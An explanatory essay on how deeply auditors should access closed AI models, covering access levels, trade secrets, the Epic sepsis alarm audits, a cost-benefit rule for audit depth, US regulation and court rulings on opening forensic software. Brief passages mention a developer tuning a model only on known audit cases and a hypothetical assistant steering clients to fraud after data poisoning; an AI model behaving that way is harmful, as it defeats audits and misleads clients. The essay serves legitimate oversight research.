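# How deeply should a proprietary AI model be audited? Risk-based access, trade secrets and incentives for voluntary audits

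## What an auditor of a closed model can and cannot see

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, which can come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Similar, older practices include accountants' audits of company books and the US Environmental Protection Agency's audits of the fuel economy figures that carmakers publish. An AI auditor often has less information to work with because many commercial models are closed, or proprietary. The developer sells the use of the model and keeps its inner workings and training data secret. An outsider can check only what the company gives them access to, and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much access auditors should have.

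The "stated criteria" in the definition matter because an audit's verdict can depend on them. COMPAS is a tool used in the US criminal justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and reported that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The two sides defined fairness differently, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts in this way.

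### Who audits, and what they check

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who hires them. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires under a contract setting the audit's scope. A third-party auditor, in their scheme, is one with no such contract, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit.

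Other writers define these categories differently, so the labels can mislead. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, uses "third-party" for auditors outside the company, including those the company pays. Used that broadly, the label alone is weak evidence of independence, and a reader also needs to know who chose the auditor and who paid.

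More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal teams can usually inspect everything, but outsiders do not find their audits credible, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Auditors with no tie to the company struggle to get the information they need, and *AI auditing* adds that they can face corporate retaliation once they publish.

Audits also differ in what they check. If a lender uses an AI model to score loan applicants, an auditor might look only at the model's outputs to see whether men and women with the same finances get the same score. She might examine the model itself to see whether its internal calculations rely on a stand-in for ethnicity. Or she might examine the lender's practices, including what staff tested before launch, who can overrule a score and how staff handle complaints. Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading AI companies to cover the whole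 organisation, partly because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

### Four kinds of access, on one loan model

Suppose the lender's model reads details from an application, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode, and returns a band from A (the safest) to E. The lender trained the model using software that worked through records of past loans and adjusted a large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the bands fitted how borrowers had repaid. The architecture is the layout in which the weights combine. For each new application, the model computes intermediate values, called activations, and then a band.

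**Black-box access** means that the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. She can invent two applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex, compare the bands they receive, and repeat the test for thousands of different incomes and jobs. If the bands differ, she has direct evidence about the model the lender actually uses. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car.

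An auditor who can only query a model cannot test every possible input. A loan application with twenty fields and ten possible values in each allows 10^20 combinations, which would take about three million years to try at a million queries a second. So she has to guess which applications matter, and she will probably miss a fault that appears only for one odd combination. She also cannot tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from a filter the lender has added. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer that knows the test cases can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

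**Grey-box access** is black-box access plus some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. Suppose two applications differ only in postcode and the model puts both in band B. A black-box auditor would see no difference between the results. A grey-box auditor might see that the model gave B a 95% chance for one address and 52% for the other, with most of the remainder on C. This would show that the postcode affects the model's probabilities and that the second applicant is close to falling into a worse band. The auditor still would not know which internal calculations produce the difference.

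The same signals can reveal more than the lender intends. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns.

**White-box access** is full access to the weights, activations and architecture. In the car comparison, the auditor can inspect every component. She can calculate how much a slight change in each input would change the result, and use that to guide her search for failures. She can also look for information that the outputs never show. The application form does not ask about ethnicity, but the model might in effect reconstruct it from postcode and employment. To check, the auditor can take applicants whose ethnicity she knows and train a small separate program to predict it from the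 activations. If the program succeeds, the information is present inside the model, though the bands may not depend on it. If it fails, that is decent evidence that the model does not sort people this way. Casper and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics, and concede that such methods are imperfect.

An auditor who has all the model's weights still does not know where the training records came from or what the lender knew when it launched the model.

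**Outside-the-box access**, a term introduced by Casper and colleagues, covers the material around the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. With this access, the auditor might learn that the training data include only people whom loan officers had approved, so the model has no repayment history for anyone they turned away. She might also find a memo that querying the model would never reveal, in which the lender's own analysts reported a gap between two groups of applicants before the launch.

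Around 2017, Facebook's news feed began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" in one of the objectives its ranking system tries to maximise. The change amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. They suggest that an earlier look at the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

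An auditor who has read all of the lender's files but never run the model cannot say with confidence how it scores people, because the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design choices and the random numbers that the weights start from. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of a hiring tool, where one dataset can produce either a discriminatory system or a fair one.

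### How the kinds of access fit together

Black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can read off the bands. Outside-the-box access is separate, since a company can give an auditor all the weights and few or no training records, or the reverse. Charnock and colleagues likewise distinguish access to the model from information about it. They also count time as a constraint. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had only about a week.

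Not everyone uses the terms this way:

- **Training data.** Brundage and colleagues put it inside white-box access. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code there, but typically not the data.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means training the model further on examples of the auditor's choosing. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues allow a basic form of it at the grey-box level.
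- **Operating records.** For Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, grey-box access means the logs and settings of a system in use, without the weights of the model underneath.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also caution that real access is often incomplete. An auditor may receive logs but no instructions, or weights but no data. The label "grey-box" alone therefore gives readers of an audit report little information, and a list of what the auditor received is more useful.

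The same paper describes a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can replay its logs but cannot inspect the model it rents. The developer can test whether someone slipped bad examples into the training data. A regulator who has only inputs and outputs must infer the cause from a substitute model, and reaches the least certain conclusion of the three.

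### Trade secrets, and telling one person in confidence

Companies that refuse deeper access often cite trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The EU's definition, in *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), adds that the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant trade. The US Code (2021) has a similar test and lists formulas, methods, programs and codes among the things that can qualify.

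The lender's weights, cleaned-up loan records and training procedure could all meet that definition. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. The lender would find it harder to protect what an outsider can learn by trying the product. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the lawful ways to acquire a trade secret under EU law include observing, studying or testing a publicly available product.

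A trade secret does not end when its owner shows it to an auditor in confidence. In *Sandlin v. Johnson*, a US appeals court explained that a trade secret ceases to exist once its owner discloses it generally, but that a person who learned it in confidence must keep it confidential as long as it remains undisclosed. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement has that duty.

The US Supreme Court ruled on the legal effect of such a promise in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register its pesticides. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. The court held that if the agency published trade secrets submitted in those years, it might be taking Monsanto's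 property and owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted before or after that period, when the law didn't guarantee confidentiality. The agency received the data for its own review in all three periods, but Monsanto's rights depended on what the government had promised about later use and disclosure.

A promise may not prevent every leak. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had argued that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to recruit them. A company can also limit what auditors could leak by having them work in a secure room on its premises, or by letting them run white-box tests remotely through an interface that never releases the weights.

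### What the auditor sees and what the public learns

An auditor can see much more than the public is told. The loan auditor, for example, could read every training record and publish two pages. Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that a company discloses to everyone, and they treat an auditor's access separately. In their proposal, the company's board and relevant executives receive the full audit report, and the public gets either a redacted version or a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

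Outsiders can also have a system's code without its weights, as when Twitter, now X, released the code skeleton of its recommendation system. Anyone could read that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow, but nobody could work out from the code alone exactly how the system behaved.

Readers of even a two-page audit summary need to know how the audit was done, because "We found no discrimination" is stronger evidence after a month with the weights and the loan files than after a week of queries. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to state what the audit left out and why, including any access that the company denied.

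There are three positions in the debate over closed models. Supporters of full transparency want companies to publish their data, code and models so that anyone can check them. Supporters of output testing alone want auditors to send inputs and judge the results. Google took a similar view in 2021, when it told the EU that such testing would always be better than direct access to source code. Supporters of risk-based access want auditors to have more access to models that could do more harm. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, for example, black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a leap in capability might require white-box access.

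## A hospital sepsis alarm and the case for matching depth to risk

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help them. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. The hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score passes it.

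Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool. Epic posted its accuracy figures on a website that only customers could access. Several groups of researchers have since tested the model on their own hospitals' patients, and their work gives a fair idea of how much an audit of outputs can reveal when a missed sepsis case may be fatal.

### What the scores showed

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan Medical School published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. The university's hospitals, Michigan Medicine, used the alarm, so the researchers were on the customer's side. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, they compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in about 38,500 hospital stays by more than 27,000 adults between December 2018 and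 October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

At the threshold Michigan Medicine had chosen, the tool raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but still missed 67% of sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one alert in eight was correct. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the tool flagged only 183 that staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Those figures depend on the threshold, because a lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore also report a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. At Michigan the model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own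 documentation.

Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It also said the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the tool on. The low threshold could account for some of the false alarms, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently, much as ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS defined fairness differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

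Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

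Other evidence favours the tool. In a trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose doctors could see the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had the usual care. A mediocre predictor can apparently still help if staff respond to it well.

### What the scores could not explain

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, that came closer to finding a cause. Cisco Research, the National Science Foundation and the university's Precision Health programme funded it. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked septic patients above the others 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when the researchers used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used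 only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, so the score the model gave them may have reflected their own suspicion, which was already evident in the record.

The researchers could not be sure of this from the scores, and Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said only that the team "suspect" it. Accuracy might also rise after a blood culture because the patient is sicker by then, with a higher temperature and lower blood pressure. To separate the two explanations, an auditor needs the list of inputs and their weights, and preferably the chance to remove an input and rerun the model. The suspicion has some support, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*,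 name this among the possible reasons for that version's poor results.

Epic disputed that any of this was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. If so, those hospitals had something close to white-box access, because the first version was a logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of its inputs. Before switching the tool on, a hospital with the right staff could have asked why an early warning depended on drugs that doctors give after they have noticed a problem.

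The Michigan researchers also had their hospital's records of who later developed sepsis, which black-box access alone does not provide. An outsider who could only submit data for invented patients would have seen how the scores changed but could not have checked whether they were right.

### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on a replacement in February 2021, before Wong's team published. Epic released the new version in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it further on its own patients' records.

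The new model is clearly better. Wong and Currey's team tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which was still computing scores in the background, did worse at every site. When the team counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new model's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90, so the old fault was mostly gone.

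Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found more mixed results in 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition Epic uses, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

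False alarms remain a problem. At the four health systems, staff would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. On a scale of 0 to 100, the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected.

An editorial published alongside the 2021 study warned that more complex models might put up "insurmountable barriers" to checks by individual hospitals. This model has not done so, because a hospital can still compare its scores with outcomes. But explaining a bad result has probably become harder, since nobody can read a large collection of decision trees the way they can read a weighted sum.

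In August 2025, four years after the first audit, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version, even though its fault had been published.

### The argument as a calculation

The argument for risk-based access can take the form of a rule about whether to open one more level, for example by adding white-box access to a test of outputs. Open it if

(chance of a serious fault) × (added chance of finding it) × (harm avoided)

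is greater than

(cost of the audit) + (chance of a leak) × (cost of a leak).

In two invented examples, each model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a deeper audit raises the chance of finding it by 30 percentage points, say from 40% to 70%. The audit costs $40,000 and carries a 1% chance of leaking secrets worth $5 million.

| | Film recommender | Hospital alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if the audit finds the fault | $200,000 | $50 million |
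| Expected benefit (0.1 × 0.3 × harm) | $6,000 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the audit | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost of a leak (0.01 × $5 million) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total expected cost | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The deeper audit costs more than it is worth for the film recommender, but it is worth nearly seventeen times its cost for the alarm. With these numbers, it breaks even when $3 million is at stake. The same comparison is a reason not to demand full openness from every model, since most of the cost stays the same even when the stakes are trivial.

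### Where the calculation is weak

The 0.3 is the least certain of these numbers. Nobody knows how much a deeper audit will add until someone has done one, and the sepsis case suggests that it can add very little, since scores and patient records were enough to expose the fault. Examining the model's internals would mostly have provided an earlier warning and a better explanation.

Often, though, the exact figure makes no difference. With $50 million at stake, raising the chance of finding the fault by 0.018 is enough to cover the $90,000. With $200,000 at stake, even going from no chance of finding it to certainty would be worth only $20,000. The guess matters for cases in between, such as $5 million, where the audit has to raise the chance by at least 0.18 and reasonable people could disagree about whether it would.

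An auditor can also work in stages, starting with outputs and asking for more access if they look wrong. An AUROC of 0.63 from a model whose vendor reported at least 0.76 is a good reason to raise the estimated chance of a fault well above 10%. Working in stages makes sense for the sepsis model, but it doesn't help find a fault that leaves no trace in the tested outputs.

How much deeper access adds also depends on what the auditor wants to know. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, wrote in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that "the degree of access required will vary with the questions raised." The NTIA said that inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, but some of the people it consulted thought that estimating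 the damage from malicious use of an advanced model could take much more access.

That is a different principle from matching depth to risk. A low-stakes question, such as whether a film recommender's training data include one customer's private messages, can need deep access. The Michigan researchers answered most of a very high-stakes question from scores. In the calculation, the question largely determines how much deeper access raises the chance of finding a fault, and the use of the model determines the harm.

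The audit's benefit also depends on whether anyone acts on the findings. If only half of the hospitals would switch off or replace a faulty alarm, the harm avoided falls from $1.5 million to $750,000. That still justifies the audit in this invented example, but Epic's first version went out of use slowly, which suggests that any real estimate should include this discount.

A company that counts only its own costs and benefits will reach a different answer. It pays the $90,000, while most of the benefit goes to patients and whoever pays for their care. Suppose lawsuits and lost sales would cost the company 5% of the harm. Its own expected benefit is then $75,000, which is less than the audit costs, so it turns down an audit with a total expected benefit of $1.5 million.

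Sometimes the company even gains from the errors. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine.

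A regulator may be too quick to demand access because a leak does not harm it. This is a drawback of the usual proposal, that a regulator or a large buyer should make the decision and perhaps pay for the audit. A leak can also harm people outside the company. NTIA points out that outside access can endanger the controls that prevent misuse of a model, and the privacy of people in the data. An audit of a hospital alarm's training records, for example, would involve real patients' files. Letting auditors work through a restricted interface, as NTIA suggests, reduces the chance of a leak and so makes deeper audits worthwhile when the stakes are lower.

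The hardest case is a model with no single use. The same general-purpose model can recommend a film and answer a nurse's question about a fever, so neither $200,000 nor $50 million is the right figure for it. One solution is to audit each product built on the model, which puts the audit closest to the harm, but a hospital that rents a model usually cannot inspect its weights. Another is to judge the model by the worst thing it is capable of, which would mean a deep audit for any very capable model, even if most of its uses are mundane. The EU's AI Act does some of both, with risk classes based on use and separate duties for general-purpose models. Neither solution gives a single number to put into the formula, so for these models the calculation is more useful for organising the argument about audit depth than for settling it.

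### How US regulators have applied the idea

Regulators rarely put a dollar figure on the harm. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework for AI models that help drug companies show the agency that a medicine is safe, effective or well made. It rates a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision compared with other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that alone decides which trial volunteers can go home without overnight monitoring scores high on both if the drug has a life-threatening side effect. A model that checks how full vials are has less influence if the manufacturer also tests a sample by hand. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company should give the agency that the model can be trusted for that job.

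The framework covers drugs and biological products, so it would not apply to Epic's alarm, but its two questions fit the alarm well. A wrong score can contribute to a death. The score's influence is harder to rate, because a doctor or nurse makes the decision, and staff who get too many false alerts may stop paying attention to them. The dollar calculation includes this effect in "harm avoided" but doesn't show it separately. The FDA is still collecting opinions on newer kinds of model. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and potential benefits of generative AI in patient care, as Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

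Another US rule deals directly with tools like the sepsis alarm, but the part that covers them is about to be removed. Under the rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a document often called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they also include the uses the tool is not meant for and a description of the training and test data. The purpose, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*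 (2024), was to let users decide whether a tool was fair, valid and safe.

This was limited outside-the-box access, and it did not vary with risk. Developers had to disclose the same 31 facts for a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital as for a sepsis alarm. Such a light duty can pass the test in the calculation even at modest stakes, since a description of training data reveals much less than the data. Its obvious limit is that the developer fills in the card. If the rule had existed in 2018, Epic could have entered its own AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

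In October 2026 ONC adopted a rule that removes the requirement from 28 December. It had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, in the words of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to "fully remove" the model card requirements from another criterion. The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model card requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules.

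The California Attorney General (2026) had compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal, and a large majority of the public comments opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC should have considered the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the tool, which has time to read a model card even if a doctor on a night shift does not. That seems right, and it weakens the first of ONC's reasons considerably. The reference to the FDA is also only partly reassuring, because many of the prediction tools built into medical records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts about such a tool will have to ask for them in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and ask again each time the vendor updates the model.

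## Trade secrets in court: when judges ordered software opened

A hospital can negotiate with a vendor over what it gets to see, but the people a tool scores usually have no contract with its maker. If the maker cites trade secrets, they have to persuade a judge to order disclosure. Results vary a lot, and American judges have reached opposite conclusions about the same DNA software in cases where defendants faced years in prison.

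### Loomis and the unexplained score

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

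Northpointe, the developer, treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check whether the score was accurate, and that using it violated his right to due process. He asked for a new sentencing hearing.

Loomis lost. The justices reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answer. But this only let him check the inputs. If the report had listed 12 arrests instead of the correct 10, he could have pointed out the mistake but not shown what his score should have been.

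The justices left COMPAS closed but limited how judges may use it. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any sentencing report that includes a score must also carry written warnings, including that the developer has invoked secrecy to withhold how it calculates scores, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

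In the FDA draft framework's terms, this lowers the tool's influence on the decision without changing the depth of the check. The facts of the case are discouraging, though the approach could work in principle. Loomis's report already said that risk scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, and the judge cited them anyway. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without them, which counted heavily against Loomis on appeal.

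The justices didn't understand COMPAS either. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. The two sides disagreed on how it used gender. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court turned it down, which Abrahamson called a mistake.

### Pickett and the DNA program

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, had to decide whether a murder defendant could inspect a program that linked him to a gun. Two men had fired into a crowd in Jersey City in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA analysis tied Pickett to a ski mask that police found nearby, but it couldn't be used on the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program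 identified him as a source of DNA on one of the guns.

TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio:

(probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead).

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. To calculate it, the program has to model complications such as fragments that went missing or came from contamination.

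Cybergenetics had published its method but kept the program's roughly 170,000 lines of source code secret. Pickett's lawyers wanted the code and its development records, including bug reports and change logs, to find out whether the program correctly implemented the published method. The trial judge denied the request in June 2020.

The appeals court reversed that decision the following February. Prosecutors had relied on 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the studies had examined the code. Eighteen other courts had refused to order it opened, but the New Jersey judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because so many relied on Perlin's testimony and on one another.

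They were also worried by problems in similar software. New York City's medical examiner had used a program called FST in thousands of prosecutions. When a federal judge ordered its code opened, a defence expert found that it dropped some DNA data from its calculation without notifying the user. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the flaw tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

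When someone asks to inspect proprietary software, New Jersey judges must now consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. In Pickett's case, the additional factor was that TrueAllele's likelihood ratio cannot be checked against a true value, whereas a laboratory can check a breathalyser's reading against a blood test.

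### How a protective order works

A protective order lets one side in a case see secret material and restricts what they do with it. Under the New Jersey ruling, the company first shows that the material is a trade secret, and the defendant then shows a need for it. If the judge is satisfied, the two sides usually try to agree on the order's terms. In Pickett's case they couldn't agree, and their proposals show which terms can be disputed.

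| | Offered by Cybergenetics and the prosecutors | Proposed by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | A defence expert with no stake in competing software | The same, plus others who agree to be bound by the order |
| Where | The prosecutor's office, under supervision | A stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics |
| With what tools | Reading on screen | Any software the inspection needs |
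| What they may copy | Handwritten notes only | Notes, and excerpts or screenshots for the expert's report |
| Penalty for a leak | $1 million automatically, even for negligence | Civil and criminal sanctions for a wilful breach |

Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through the code. He meant this as a reason against reviewing it, but the appeals court took it as proof that reading on screen with a pen and paper was no real inspection. The court left the details to the trial judge but clearly preferred the defence's terms. It found no earlier case with an automatic penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted, and noted that a federal court in California that hears some of the world's costliest patent disputes has no such penalty in its model order.

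The trial court issued its order on 1 March 2021. A few days later, The Markup reported that defence teams in two TrueAllele cases had won a copy of the code that they could run and test, instead of the read-only iPad they had been told they would get.

Under terms like the defence's, the expert then writes a report that may quote lines of code, and the lawyers file it under seal. The judge and both sides can read it and argue about it, but the expert can't show it to a journalist or use it for another client. The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* opens by referring to protection against use "for any purpose other than prosecuting this litigation". The judge who issued an order can punish a breach as contempt of court, and can also lift the order. The public got to see FST's code because the judge lifted the order after ProPublica asked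 for the code's release.

### The same program in other courts

Three weeks after the Pickett ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania (2021) quoted it and ordered that TrueAllele's code be disclosed to another defendant, also under a protective order. Most judges have ruled against disclosure. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 state cases, and the company ended up under an order to produce the code in only two of them, Pickett's and one in Virginia.

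The most important recent refusal to open source code is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's decision in *United States v. Anderson* (2026). Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele put the likelihood ratio for his DNA on the gun at 11.5 trillion. His lawyers wanted TrueAllele's source code. They already had its algorithm, use of a computer running it, the DNA profiles in the case, about 27,000 other profiles to test, and a log of changes and bug fixes. This amounts to black-box access with some useful outside-the-box documents.

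The judges thought TrueAllele could be assessed well enough without the code, and refused to authorise "a fishing expedition" through it. The federal court had to decide whether the method was reliable enough to put before a jury, and one consideration was whether anyone could test it. A laboratory can do so by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether TrueAllele names the wrong ones. Cybergenetics had also run the evidence through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios.

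The refusal seems reasonable on those facts. Tests on mixtures from known people can expose a false match, but they can't show that a ratio of 11.5 trillion should have been 11.5 billion. That difference would hardly matter to a jury. Whether a ratio of 50 should have been 5 might matter a great deal, and in a case like that the New Jersey approach looks better, especially if other programs disagreed.

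The Anderson case also suggests a drawback of protective orders. A defence expert testified that software has on average six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about a thousand errors in TrueAllele. This industry average did not impress the judges, particularly as the defence had experts who had seen TrueAllele's code in another case. But if an order like New Jersey's covered that earlier inspection, the experts were not allowed to use what they had found.

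### Should the privilege exist?

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege, meaning a right to withhold evidence even if it is relevant, in criminal cases. In her view, trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking what a company has built, and a defendant who wants to test the evidence is not a rival. Judges can already refuse requests that are irrelevant or too broad, and can use a protective order to deal with the risk of a leak. On her account, a privilege adds only the power to withhold evidence that the defence has shown it needs. She also disputed that such a privilege had deep roots in criminal law.

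The companies make two distinct replies. The first is that rivals could copy their code. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that secrecy gave Cybergenetics its advantage over them. Anyone who obtains source code can copy it in seconds. If rivals could do that, a company would struggle to recover its development costs, and fewer companies would make the investment.

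The other reply is that outsiders don't need the code. "Lawyers read, scientists test," Perlin says in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. This has some support in a paper that prosecutors cited when they asked the New Jersey judges to reconsider. In it, the creator of STRmix (TrueAllele's main competitor) and colleagues write that, in their experience, testing usually turns up odd behaviour first and the code then explains it. They also consider the FST flaw minor. The judges had accepted that testing came first for STRmix's own errors, but thought reading the code had been crucial for FST.

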